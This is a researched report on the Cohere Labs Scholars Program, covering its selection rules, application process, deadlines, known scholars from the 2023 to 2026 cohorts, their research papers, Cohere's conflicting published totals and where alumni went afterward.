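# The Cohere Labs Scholars Program: Cohorts, Selection and Alumni Careers

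## How scholars are selected, from the 2022 launch to the 2026 intake

The Cohere Labs Scholars Program is a full-time, paid research apprenticeship of about eight months at Cohere Labs, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Each January, a small group of early-career researchers joins the lab with the job title Research Scholar. Each scholar works on a machine-learning project with experienced mentors and aims to release a paper or open-source code. Cohorts are named after the year they start. The first started in January 2023, and Cohere recruited the fourth for January 2026.

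Cohere is a Toronto company that builds large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and sells them mainly to businesses. In an August 2026 advertisement for a separate program, *Research Internship (Winter 2027)* (2026), it called itself "the leading security-first enterprise AI company". Its research lab, Cohere Labs, grew out of for.ai, a collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers set up in 2017 so that newcomers could work with experienced researchers. Two of for.ai's founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. According to Cohere Labs' *Shaping the frontier of ML research*, the company revived the name in June 2022 for a dedicated lab, Cohere For AI, and renamed it Cohere Labs in April 2025. The lab also runs an open science community, a volunteer network that it says has 4,500 members in 150 countries. These volunteers are not scholars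 unless Cohere hires them as scholars.

Sara Hooker, a former Google Brain researcher who headed the lab at the time, launched the program in September 2022. In Jeremy Kahn's Fortune column *Expanding access to cutting edge A.I. might be the key...*, she argued that very few places let people run large experiments on language models, and that newcomers without the right university background seldom get in. She said large technology companies suffer from groupthink because they hire the same people who used to fill academic AI labs. "We want to find new spaces that exist outside that system," Hooker said. She had helped set up Google's research lab in Ghana, and she rejected the idea that recruiting more widely slows progress, arguing that more diverse teams innovate more. Kahn's column cites no study for that last claim.

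The terms have stayed much the same since. Cohere pays an "industry competitive salary", according to Cohere Labs' *Charting new paths into ML research*, the program page from late 2025, but it has given no figure there or in the job postings. Cohere's *Research Scholar*, the posting for the 2026 cohort, lists the company's benefits for full-time employees, including health and dental cover, a stipend for co-working space and six weeks of vacation. It does not explain how the vacation applies to an eight-month job. Scholars also get mentors and access to the lab's computing resources, whose size Cohere has not specified.

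Mentors, not scholars, propose the projects, and the lab matches each scholar to one by skills, interests and background. For the 2025 cohort, most projects concerned natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with human language. For 2026, Cohere described the field more broadly as "AI problems at scale", with efficiency, multilingual models and safety as examples.

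Scholars work remotely, but they may use a Cohere office if they live near one or are visiting a city that has one. In the 2025 and 2026 postings, Cohere offered no relocation support and said it could not sponsor visas, so scholars work from a country where they already have the right to work. This suits people who want to stay where they are, but it rules out the chance to move to North America, one of the usual attractions of a job at a lab there.

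### The publication rule

Cohere's two descriptions of the entry requirements for the first cohort are hard to reconcile. Under the launch announcement of 22 September 2022, which survives in full as Datanami's *Cohere For AI Announces ML Scholars Program* (2022), applicants needed neither a degree nor formal research experience, and "the one criterion for selection" was that they could not already have published a machine-learning paper. A week later, after speaking to Hooker, Kahn also reported a ban on previous papers, but called it "one of the criteria".

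In the job posting for the same cohort, also titled *Research Scholar*, Cohere encouraged applications "regardless of previous academic experience or publication record". Under "You may be a good fit", it listed a strong engineering background, good communication skills and not having published machine-learning research yet. It urged people to apply even if they did not match every point.

The first of those phrases may be less of a contradiction than it seems, since it was probably meant to reassure people with no papers rather than to invite people with many. The closing line is harder to reconcile because it turns the requirement into a preference. Someone with one minor co-authored paper could reasonably have been put off by the announcement but encouraged to apply by the posting. Cohere also did not define "published", so it is unclear whether a preprint or a short workshop paper counted.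 Papers in other fields did not matter, so a physicist with many publications would have qualified.

No copy of the 2024 cohort's job posting has turned up. Hooker advertised the round to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list on 4 September 2023, a week before the deadline. The message, *Cohere For AI Scholars Program* (Hooker, 2023), described the program as "an alternative point of entry into NLP research" and did not mention publications. Cohere also wrote a blog post about the round, which Plushcap, a site that condenses company blogs, dates to July 2023 (*July 2023 Summaries*, 2023). Plushcap's summary says applicants needed no research degree or experience and does not mention publications either. This omission is weak evidence, since the summary condenses almost 1,200 words into one paragraph.

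By August 2024 Cohere had dropped its bar on applicants who had already published. In its posting for the 2025 cohort it wrote, "We will accept scholars who have previously published", and explained in the same sentence that it wanted to help would-be researchers who meet "great obstacles" on their way into the field. Cohere repeated the sentence word for word a year later for the 2026 cohort. By then it had also removed being unpublished from its list of qualities that make a good fit, and had added a passion for open-ended problems and the grit to keep going through failure.

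So the change came with either the 2024 or the 2025 cohort, and the available documents do not show which. The wording of the 2025 posting is only weak evidence for 2025. It sounds as if it is announcing something new, but Cohere repeated the sentence for 2026, when the change was no longer new. The 2024 posting would probably show which cohort came first under the change.

Cohere's brief reason for accepting published applicants amounts to a different view of who counts as an outsider. In 2022 the lab treated the lack of a publication record as a sign that an applicant lacked access. The advantage of this criterion is that anyone can check it. It also excludes PhD students who already have papers, the applicants most likely to win an open competition and least in need of an alternative way in.

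Having one paper is a poor measure of a person's access to mentors or computing power. The rule would have excluded a self-taught programmer who had helped with a single volunteer project, or a member of the lab's own open science community who had become a co-author there. Cohere now welcomes repeat applications as a sign of commitment, but under the rule, a rejected candidate who spent the following year producing a paper would have been ineligible the next time.

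Accepting published applicants solves those problems but creates another, because a doctoral student at a wealthy university with several papers may now apply on the same terms as everyone else. Cohere justified the change by pointing to people who face obstacles, but it did not limit the change to them, and neither posting requires evidence of an obstacle. Whether a well-published student displaces a less experienced applicant depends on the reviewers' judgment. In the Q&A on its August 2025 program page, Cohere Labs wrote that it was "particularly interested" in candidates with strong engineering skills, creative thinking, and few or no published papers. The old criterion therefore survives as a preference, close to what the 2022 job posting described.

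The program requires less formal preparation than other routes into Cohere. The listing for the company's Winter 2027 research internship, for example, gives a PhD as the required degree level.

### Deadlines and program dates

Applications for the first cohort closed in November. Cohere then moved the deadline forward to September and, from 2024, to the end of August.

| Cohort | Application deadline | Program dates | Source |
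|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 November 2022 | 9 January–25 August 2023 | Datanami (deadline), Cohere (dates) |
| 2024 | 11 September 2023 | January–August 2024 | Hooker |
| 2025 | 30 August 2024 | 6 January–29 August 2025 | Cohere |
| 2026 | 29 August 2025 | 12 January–29 August 2026 | Cohere |

The earlier deadline gives the lab much more time to choose scholars. It had nine weeks between the deadline and the first day of work for the 2023 cohort, and more than nineteen for the 2026 cohort. The program's length has barely changed. For cohorts with exact dates available, it runs for 33 or 34 weeks, slightly less than the eight months Cohere describes.

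Cohere gave two different end dates for the 2025 cohort. Its blog post about that round, which Cohere dates to 11 August 2024, listed the program as running from January to July 2025, according to Plushcap's summary, *Cohere For AI Scholars Program*. The lab's event page for applicants, *Scholars Info Session!!* (2024), gave the same months, but the job posting gave an end date of 29 August. The posting is the better guide because it has exact days, and only an end in August fits the eight-month apprenticeship that Cohere described in the same paragraph. All these dates were announced in advance, so individual scholars may have finished earlier or later.

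### The application, using the 2026 round as an example

Applications open in August. For the 2026 cohort, Cohere held a live information session on 15 August 2025 and later linked to the recording in the job posting. It also pointed applicants to a guide on preparing their materials. The deadline was 11 p.m. Mountain time on 29 August (05:00 UTC on 30 August), and Cohere warned that it would not consider late applications.

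The posting does not list what applicants had to submit. That information comes from one unsuccessful candidate, the data scientist Andreas Stöffelbauer, who put his application online. As Stöffelbauer (2025), in *Cohere Labs Scholars Program 2026*, describes it, there were two parts:

1. A five-minute video about possible extensions to one of Cohere's recent research papers.
2. A personal statement of fewer than 500 words.

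The video is the more unusual of the two. The applicant has to read a current paper closely enough to see what work remains, think of a next step, and explain it in a few minutes. The task doesn't require a degree or a publication, which suits a program that claims to disregard both. It also lets reviewers compare a software engineer with a doctoral student, whose résumés have little in common. People who already read research papers for a living still have an advantage.

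The video exercise also partly reconciles two early descriptions of the program. Hooker told Kahn in 2022 that the lab would choose people for the strength of their ideas and the projects they wanted to pursue, but the launch announcement said mentors would propose the projects. By 2025 Cohere was telling applicants they did not need to propose a project. The video lets the lab judge a candidate's ideas without any commitment to carry them out.

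In the personal statement, Stöffelbauer described working at Microsoft and Skyscanner, teaching machine learning part-time at the London School of Economics, and doing an independent research project on training models that connect images with text. This experience is close to the engineering background Cohere asked for in the posting, which listed open-source contributions, past work experience or a portfolio as suitable evidence. Stöffelbauer also wrote of wanting to work as a research engineer after the program.

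He did not get past what he called the initial round. He published his account on 23 September 2025, so at least one rejection went out within 25 days of the deadline. He gives no reason for the decision, and a single rejection is not enough to establish what reviewers valued or what successful applications looked like. Earlier cohorts may not have had to submit the same materials.

The phrase "initial round" implies at least one more round. No account found from Cohere or an applicant describes a coding test, an interview or the number of stages. There were more than four months between the deadline and the start date, which was enough time for several rounds. After choosing the new scholars, the lab matches them to projects and mentors.

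### Application counts and acceptance rates

The program's acceptance rate can't be calculated because no count of applicants has been found for any cohort. The program pages from 2025 and the event page for the 2024 information session don't include one. The *C4AI Newsletter September 2024* (2024) doesn't mention applications either, although the lab sent it to followers in the days after the 2025 cohort's deadline and it would have been a natural place to announce a large turnout. Cohere may still have given a figure elsewhere, such as in a recorded information session or a staff member's post.

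Cohere Labs counted 21 scholars over its first three cohorts, an average of seven a year. With seven places, the acceptance rate would be 3.5% for 200 applications, 0.7% for 1,000 and about 0.2% for 3,000. These application totals are hypothetical. The average counts only people who took up a place, so if some candidates turned down an offer, the share of applicants offered a place was slightly higher.

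Even real acceptance rates would need careful comparison between years. When Cohere began to accept people with publications, more people could apply, but as far as is known the number of places did not grow in proportion. A lower acceptance rate after that could reflect the wider eligibility rule, and would not by itself mean that unpublished engineers faced worse odds. Checking this would require separate counts of applicants and admissions for published and unpublished people.

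## The 2023 and 2024 cohorts

A May 2024 capture of Cohere's staff page lists nine Research Scholars: Luiza Pozzobon, Viraat Aryabumi, Nikolas Gritsch, John Dang, Luísa Shimabucoro, Ayomide Odumakinde, Younesse Kaddar, Aakanksha (who publishes under a single name) and Arash Ahmadian. This is the best evidence for either cohort, but it shows who held the job that month rather than who started in January. Pozzobon and Ahmadian were already writing papers at the lab in 2023, which leaves seven known members of the 2024 cohort.

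No known Cohere announcement lists the 2023 scholars, so their names have to come from personal accounts and the affiliation lines on papers. Affiliation lines are weak evidence because they give a workplace but no job title, and the lab also had regular researchers and volunteers.

### Members of the 2023 cohort

The only personal account from 2023 is *Research 101*, an unsigned blog post evidently by Max Marion. The author describes finishing the Scholars Program "in October" and publishing a first paper during it, on removing data from a language model's training set. Marion is the lead author of a September 2023 paper on this subject, and the blog's address includes the name Max. The cohort was due to finish on 25 August, so Marion either started late or stayed on for a month or more.

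Pozzobon was at the lab by April 2023, the date of Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues' *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The team was collecting data for that paper in February, a month after the first cohort started. Pozzobon still gave the lab as an affiliation in March 2024, so the staff page was probably not out of date in May. Pozzobon most likely joined as a 2023 scholar and kept the title after the program's scheduled end, but may instead have held another post in 2023 and become a scholar in 2024.

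The case for Ahmadian is similar, but the evidence is later. In September 2023 he listed the lab as an affiliation, along with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research institute. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, also lists him as first author of a 2023 paper on quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. He later said on the podcast TalkRL that his main focus had become training models on human preferences.

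Ted Zadouri and Meriem Boubdir are probable members at best, because the only evidence for them is affiliation lines on papers. Zadouri led the September 2023 paper that Ahmadian co-wrote, and Boubdir led one that appeared in November. Boubdir gave a personal email address while the four co-authors gave Cohere ones, which would fit an outside collaborator as well as a scholar whose contract had ended.

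Zadouri's project was on mixture-of-experts models, in which a small "router" network decides how much each of several sub-networks, called experts, contributes to an answer. These models need a lot of memory because the computer has to hold every expert at once. In *Pushing Mixture of Experts to the Limit*, Zadouri, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) froze an existing model and added tiny experts that only rescale or slightly adjust its internal signals. With ten of the smallest experts, they changed 0.32% of the parameters (the adjustable numbers) of a three-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 59.93 on eight unfamiliar tasks, compared with 60.06 when they retrained all of it.

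Developers often rank language models by asking people which of two answers is better and converting the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 such comparisons between two models and shuffled their order. The ratings were stable when one model won 60% of the time, but when the two were almost equal, the order could determine which was rated higher. They recommend averaging over at least 100 shuffles.

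### Pozzobon's work on toxic output

Pozzobon's three papers on toxic text form the longest run of work by any scholar in these two cohorts. The first examined how toxicity is measured. Researchers commonly score text with Perspective API, an online tool that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Its maintainers retrain it from time to time, often without telling users. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged text of a standard collection of about 100,000 prompts, which other researchers had first scored in 2020. They report 49% fewer toxic prompts, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. Rescoring also moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd out of 37 on a widely used benchmark.

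The second paper proposed a remedy for toxic output itself. In Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues' *Goodtriever* (2023), the language model stays as it is but gets two searchable stores of example comments, one toxic and one not. Before the model picks each next word, the system looks up the most similar passages in both stores and sees which words followed them. It then combines three sets of scores:

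probability of next word = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the model's own score for a word, z⁺ its score from the non-toxic store and z⁻ its score from the toxic store. The setting α controls how much the stores affect the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A word that is common after similar toxic passages but rare after harmless ones becomes less likely. A developer can teach the system about a new kind of abuse by adding examples to a store, without retraining.

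Pozzobon and colleagues tested this on 10,000 harmless prompts. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score from each set and averaged those scores. The average was 0.39 for the unmodified GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, and 0.22 with Goodtriever. The best earlier method, DExperts, scored slightly lower at 0.21, but Goodtriever took 43% less time to generate text and used a third as many parameters. The scores come from Perspective API, and the team rescored the earlier methods' output, as its first paper had recommended.

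*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) extended this English-only work to nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Few languages have large collections of labeled toxic comments, so the team machine-translated comments from English. For languages with plenty of data, the translated comments cut toxicity by 38% on average, compared with 33% for comments originally written in those languages. This is encouraging for languages without such collections, but the two sets of comments also differed in size and content, so the five-point gap may have little to do with translation. In the three languages with less data, Goodtriever cut toxicity by 31% and DExperts by 12%.

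By then Pozzobon was also affiliated with the University of Campinas in Brazil. The Goodtriever paper, from October 2023, is the first to list that affiliation. All three papers passed peer review. The ACL Anthology's author page, *Luiza Pozzobon*, lists two at the 2023 EMNLP conference, one of the main venues for language research, and the third at its sister conference, ACL, in 2024.

### Marion's account of the program

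Marion started with a set question, whether a developer can discard part of a model's training text without making the model worse. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave every passage in a sample of web text a perplexity score, which measures how poorly a language model predicts it. They kept only the lowest-, middle- or highest-scoring passages and trained a new model on each selection. The middle selections worked best. Small models trained on the middle 30% predicted unseen text 0.8% better than models trained on everything, and those trained on the middle 50% did just under 1% better. Selecting passages by either of two more elaborate quality measures never beat using the full dataset.

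The gains are tiny, but surprisingly, discarding 70% of the text did no harm. It did not reduce training compute, because the small models all trained for the same number of steps, repeating the remaining text more often.

The team got the best scores with a 52-billion-parameter Cohere model, which a self-taught engineer could not have used at home. Zadouri's team ran its experiments on large clusters of Google's TPU chips. These two projects show some of the computing resources available to scholars.

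In *Research 101*, Marion compares the eight months to "an accelerated first year of a PhD", with less worry about what to study because the lab had already chosen the problem. The start went badly. Marion spent about a week too long reading papers in search of a ready-made measure of data quality, until someone at the lab said to "Just start coding!" Later advice in the post is just as practical:

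- Change one thing at a time (Marion gives this rule twice).
- Establish a baseline early.
- Try an idea on a model that trains in about two hours before using one that takes 29.

Writing the paper took far longer than expected. Marion compares it to moving house, where clearing the cupboards turns out to be half the job after the furniture is out. Co-authors disagreed about the text, and the figures needed redoing. The publication dates support this account, as Marion's, Zadouri's and Boubdir's papers and *Goodtriever* all came out between September and November 2023, after the cohort's planned end. Cohere Labs expects scholars to "work towards publication within the program period", which looks optimistic for 2023. The delays may also help explain why some people stayed longer.

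Marion found the uncertainty stressful. An engineer usually knows what to build, but a researcher may spend weeks on a strange result that turns out to be a bug. At the end of the post, Marion says the most important lesson was to be less self-critical.

### Members of the 2024 cohort

Shimabucoro is the best-documented member. Cohere Labs calls her a "2024 Scholar" and links to her reflection on the experience. On her website, she dates her start to early 2024 and names four mentors, including Hooker. She was a computer science undergraduate at the University of São Paulo and had already done research there and as an intern at the University of Edinburgh. Her project, *LLM See, LLM Do*, examined how a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits, and how developers can steer this by choosing the data.

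Her Edinburgh work led to a paper at a 2023 workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. So either Cohere had stopped excluding published applicants by the 2024 round, or it did not count workshop papers.

Dang came with more formal training. On a personal website, Dang uses the title Research Scholar and lists a bachelor's degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a master's completed there in December 2023. Dang had also worked on machine learning for self-driving cars at Motional and for drones at Skydio, and on software at Amazon. The Org's *John Dang*, a third-party profile, dates the start at Cohere to January 2024. Dang's main project was a way to produce feedback data in many languages, so that developers can train models on people's preferences beyond English.

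The evidence that the other five were scholars comes from the staff page, and public credits identify some of their projects. In its September 2024 newsletter, Cohere For AI named Odumakinde first among the leaders of *Multilingual Arbitrage*. Developers often train a small model on the output of one larger "teacher", which may be good in some languages and poor in others. *Multilingual Arbitrage* used several teachers and sampled from each where it was strongest.

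The lab also listed Gritsch first on *Nexus*, a mixture-of-experts design that lets developers add experts after the original training, and second on *BAM*, a related method for building mixture-of-experts models from existing models.

Aakanksha's project was *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. Underline's conference speaker page for Arash Ahmadian lists Aakanksha as the first of the paper's seven authors. The team compared ways of training a model for several languages and cultures at once, so that the model avoids both harms recognized everywhere and harms specific to one place. Aakanksha was also first author of *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, a 2024 workshop paper on balancing safety and performance across languages.

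No project is confirmed for Aryabumi or Kaddar. Cohere Labs lists other papers by scholars, including one on whether code in the training data helps with tasks other than programming, but does not name their authors.

### Backgrounds and the program's stated aim

The table covers all twelve people. "Not confirmed" means that the evidence above does not settle the point.

| Name | Cohort | Evidence of scholar status | Graduate degree or paper before starting | Known base |
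|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marion | 2023 | Own account | No earlier paper; no graduate degree mentioned | Austin, Texas |
| Pozzobon | Probably 2023 | Staff page, May 2024 | Not confirmed | University of Campinas, Brazil |
| Ahmadian | Probably 2023 | Staff page, May 2024 | Not confirmed | Toronto, Canada |
| Zadouri | Possibly 2023 | Affiliation line only | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Boubdir | Possibly 2023 | Affiliation line only | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
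| Shimabucoro | 2024 | Cohere Labs, staff page and own website | Workshop paper | University of São Paulo, Brazil |
| Dang | 2024 | Staff page and own website | Master's degree | Los Angeles, California |
| Aakanksha | 2024 | Staff page | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Aryabumi | 2024 | Staff page | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Gritsch | 2024 | Staff page | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
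| Kaddar | 2024 | Staff page | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Odumakinde | 2024 | Staff page | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Excluding Zadouri and Boubdir, there were ten scholars. Two, Dang and Shimabucoro, already had a graduate degree or a paper. Marion had no earlier paper and seems to have come from engineering, since the blog post mentions a performance review at KUNGFU.AI, apparently a previous employer. The other seven cannot be classified. Pozzobon and Ahmadian had university ties, but an affiliation line does not show whether someone was a doctoral student or a research assistant.

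Dang and Shimabucoro were at the start of their careers, but both had already worked in university machine-learning groups, so neither was the kind of applicant with no research experience whom Cohere says it welcomes. Marion is closer to that description. Three people are too few to show what was typical, and they may not be representative, since people with a research record are more likely to keep a website that lists it.

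Two of the ten were based at Brazilian universities, and three were in the United States or Canada. The locations of the other five are unconfirmed. The known locations are approximate. Marion mentions living in Austin after college but doesn't say where the application came from, and Pozzobon's link to Campinas first appears several months into the job. Cohere says three cohorts covered 18 countries, a much wider spread than these five locations show.

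## The 2025 and 2026 cohorts and Cohere's published totals

Diana Abagyan, Ammar Khairi and Srishti Gureja are the best-documented scholars of the 2025 cohort. Yiyang (Oliver) Nan had the same job title but started in July 2024, halfway between two cohorts. David Mora and Oliver Bolton may also have been scholars, but the only evidence is an affiliation line on a paper. No names have turned up for the 2026 cohort.

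### Members of the 2025 cohort

*Thank You for Joining Connect 2025!*, Cohere Labs' page of recordings from its conference, lists Abagyan as a Research Scholar. It also lists Marzieh Fadaee as head of the lab, a post she took up around September 2025, so Abagyan probably stayed on after the cohort's planned end on 29 August, as some 2023 scholars seem to have done. No account of Abagyan's education or earlier work has turned up.

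The evidence for Khairi comes partly from social media. In mid-2025 Fadaee shared a Bluesky post about a project that "our scholar Ammar led". In a newsletter that summer, Cohere Labs (2025) named Khairi first among the leaders of that project's paper, *When Life Gives You Samples*. A language model often does better if it writes several answers and a second step picks the best one. Khairi's team found that standard ways of doing this miss gains in languages other than English, and reported a 12% gain from a new selection method that needs only five answers.

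*CV 2023* (Khairi, 2023) lists an engineering degree from the University of Khartoum in Sudan and a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of Edinburgh. Between the degrees, Khairi worked in Khartoum as a software developer and then as a data scientist, using satellite images to monitor crops. The CV also lists three papers from 2020 to 2022. It predates the program, so only the name and field link it to the scholar.

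Srishti Gureja writes on a personal website, "I was a Research Scholar at Cohere until July of 2025", about a month before the cohort's planned end. On another version of the site, Gureja mentions winning one of 12 awards in 2023 for contributors to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A third-party profile on The Org also lists engineering work at the company Writesonic and a role leading research for Expedition Aya, a Cohere project.

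Developers often train coding models on solutions that another model wrote, keeping only those that pass automatic tests. A model usually writes the tests too. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* that requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's average score by three points. Requiring more than two lowered the score, because the filter removed too many of the harder problems. Designing better tests helped more than adding extra ones.

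Cohere recruited this cohort under the earliest known posting that accepted published applicants. Khairi and Gureja had both published, and Abagyan's team cites Gureja's 2024 paper. The first cohort's rule, read strictly, would have excluded Khairi but might not have excluded Gureja, whose paper may have come out after the application deadline.

### Nan, Mora and Bolton

Cohere did not always start scholars in January. Nan's *Curriculum Vitae* gives July 2024 as the start of the Research Scholar job, two months after Nan finished a master's in computer science at Brown University. The job involved multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Nan also has a bachelor's degree from the University of Michigan and lists a 2024 conference paper.

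Nan also co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. As The Logic reported, the team found that some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its lab, and Cohere competes with the companies they criticized.

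As with Zadouri and Boubdir, an affiliation line is not enough to show whether Mora or Bolton was a scholar, because not everyone who leads a paper at the lab is one. Daniel D'souza, for example, led a paper there in 2025 as a research engineer.

In *The Art of Asking* (2025), Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues rewrote machine-translated training prompts to suit each language and culture. In their German example, a question about Thanksgiving became one about Christmas. Training on a mix of culturally adapted and more difficult prompts raised a model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 52.5% to 57.2%.

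In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict the best way to merge several specialized models into one. On average, its choices closed 65.0% of the performance gap between non-specialist and specialist models, compared with 41.8% for the best single merging method. The paper came out in January 2026, when the fourth cohort was due to start, so if Bolton was a scholar, it was probably in 2025.

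| Name | Cohort | Evidence of scholar status | Graduate degree or paper before starting | Known base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abagyan | 2025 | Cohere conference page | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Khairi | 2025 | Post shared by Fadaee | Master's degree and papers | London, UK (2023) |
| Gureja | 2025 | Own website | 2024 paper | Not confirmed |
| Nan | Started July 2024 | Own CV | Master's degree and paper | Brown University, Rhode Island |
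| Mora | Possibly 2025 | Affiliation line only | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Bolton | Possibly 2025 | Affiliation line only | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

### Abagyan's work on tokenizers

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into short pieces from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list from the languages they want the model to learn. Text in other languages then breaks into many more pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. Those languages are also harder to add later.

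In *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to build the tokenizer's list from far more languages at the start. They divided 62 languages into three regional groups and trained two models for each group, mainly on English, computer code and the group's own languages. One model had a tokenizer covering only the group, while the other had a "universal" tokenizer covering all 62. To stop widely used languages from dominating the universal list, the team weighted each language by the amount of text available and by its family and script.

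The team then trained the models further on a mix that included the languages from outside their group. Cohere's Command A model compared their answers with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the new model's answer. These are the averages for the added languages:

| Model's original language group | Win rate with group tokenizer | Win rate with universal tokenizer |
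|---|---|---|
| European | 17.6% | 37.4% |
| Asian | 11.7% | 29.5% |
| Middle Eastern and Indic | 22.8% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 20.2%, slightly more than the largest gap in the table. In the original languages, the two kinds of model were within about half a percentage point of each other. The universal tokenizer also let models adapt more than eight times faster. It helped with seven languages that neither the tokenizer nor the original training had covered, though by at most five points.

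The models with the universal tokenizer also had an advantage unrelated to the tokenizer, because text in the added languages made up 5% of their original training mix. When the team removed that text, the universal tokenizer still gave a significant improvement, so the earlier training on those languages cannot explain the whole result.

One group did slightly worse with the universal tokenizer. Before the further training, the Middle Eastern and Indic model scored 36.5% on a reading test, compared with 38.1% with its own tokenizer.

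All the models were small, with 3.3 billion parameters, so the results may not fully apply to commercial models. Training one still took 11 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Conflicting totals

Cohere Labs has published two sets of totals on its program page, and they do not agree.

| Total | Page captured in August 2025 | Capture dated June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts | 3 | 3 |
| Scholars | 21 | Not given |
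| Countries represented | 9 | 18 |
| Published papers | 25 | 14 |
| Project mentors | More than 25 | More than 25 |

The text in the June 2026 capture is almost certainly older than the capture itself. If these figures were in date order, the program would have lost 11 papers and gained nine countries without adding a cohort. The featured papers in the June 2026 capture all predate 2025, while the August 2025 page includes Abagyan's and Khairi's. The text also gives the number of cohorts as three, although the fourth was due to start in January 2026. By December 2025 Cohere had replaced the page with a redesign that gives no totals.

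The older text uses the name Cohere Labs, which the lab adopted in April 2025, so Cohere probably wrote or last edited it between April and August that year. It should not be cited as an update.

Eleven new papers in four months would be a lot for a program of this size, so either the older total was out of date or Cohere changed which papers it counts. At least 16 papers released by August 2025 either have a known scholar among their main authors or appear on Cohere's list of scholars' work. One is *To Code, or Not To Code?*, which Viraat Aryabumi of the 2024 cohort presented at Connect 2025. A total of 25 is plausible, especially if Cohere includes papers with a scholar as a minor co-author.

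The total of 21 scholars also fits the names found so far. Fourteen people, including Nan, had the job title, described themselves as scholars or were called scholars by Cohere staff. Counting Zadouri, Boubdir, Mora and Bolton would bring the number to 18. If Cohere counted Nan, three to seven scholars remain unidentified.

The number of countries is the hardest to explain. Cohere doesn't define "countries represented", which could refer to citizenship, residence or both. Under any fixed definition, the number for the same three cohorts should not fall from 18 to 9, so Cohere must have changed its method or corrected a mistake.

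If countries are counted by residence, 18 is very unlikely. The seven scholars whose base is known are in only four countries: Brazil, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. To reach 18, the other 14 scholars would each have to live in a different country outside those four. A total of nine would require only five more countries among the 14. The known bases are approximate, and some scholars may have moved before starting, but small corrections would not make 18 much more likely.

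A broader definition could explain the higher total of 18. If Cohere counted both where scholars came from and where they lived, one person could add two countries. Khairi, for instance, studied and worked in Sudan before moving to the UK. Counting citizenship alone could produce either total, and the scholars' citizenships are not public. Nine most likely refers to residence and 18 to something broader, but Cohere has not confirmed this.

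### The change of leadership in 2025

Sara Hooker, who had launched the program, announced in the summer of 2025 that she was leaving Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* (2025), Hooker said she would stay through September to oversee applications to the Scholars Program. Fadaee, who replaced her, had joined Cohere as a senior research scientist in early 2023, so she had worked there during all three cohorts. She also co-wrote Abagyan's and Gureja's papers.

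At about the same time, Joelle Pineau, who had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, became Cohere's chief AI officer. Her new job included overseeing Cohere Labs and the company's research and product development. BetaKit asked Cohere about its strategy for the lab but had received no reply by publication.

No source links the new leadership to a change in the program's size, terms or selection. Hooker decided to stay for the applications, which suggests that Cohere wanted to avoid disrupting the 2026 round. Fadaee had promoted that round on Bluesky, where she wrote that "Entry points matter" and that early-career researchers were getting fewer chances to start.

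Cohere Labs lists five research interests on the redesigned program page: multilingual models, multimodal models, efficiency, inference (running a model after training) and social impact. It redesigned the page after Fadaee's promotion, but earlier scholars had already worked on most of these subjects.

### The 2026 cohort and applications for 2027

Cohere scheduled the 2026 program for 12 January to 29 August, and Cohere Labs still listed the Scholars Program on its website in June 2026. However, no announcement, personal profile or paper found so far identifies a 2026 scholar, so it is unclear who took part or how many people did.

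The names of this cohort's scholars may still become public. No announcement has turned up for the 2023 or 2025 group either, and much of what is known about those scholars comes from their papers. Some papers appear only after the program ends, as Gureja's did.

No call for 2027 applications has been found. On the usual schedule, applications would have opened in August 2026 and scholars would start in January 2027. Nothing in Cohere's listing for its Winter 2027 research internship suggests that the internship replaces the Scholars Program.

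The missing call is not evidence that the program has ended. Cohere may have advertised the round somewhere the searches missed, or taken the posting down after the deadline. No copy of the 2024 cohort's posting has turned up either, but that cohort went ahead.

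## Where scholars went afterward

Five of the 14 confirmed scholars have publicly known positions after the program. Arash Ahmadian, Viraat Aryabumi and Yiyang (Oliver) Nan took research or technical jobs at Cohere. Luísa Shimabucoro took a research internship there and later described herself as an incoming doctoral student at Stanford. Luiza Pozzobon is a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The later positions of the other nine are unknown.

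Cohere has given only a list of destinations, without names, numbers or job titles. On a version of the program page from late 2025, Cohere Labs put five logos under the heading "Where scholars have gone after the program": Cohere, Cohere Labs, Mosaic Research (the AI research team of the data company Databricks), Stanford AI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The page's address ended in "scholars-test", so it may have been a draft.

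Shimabucoro could account for the Stanford logo, and several people could account for Cohere's. No identified scholar has a confirmed link to Mosaic Research or Nvidia. The logos don't include the University of Washington, so the list is either selective or older than Pozzobon's move there.

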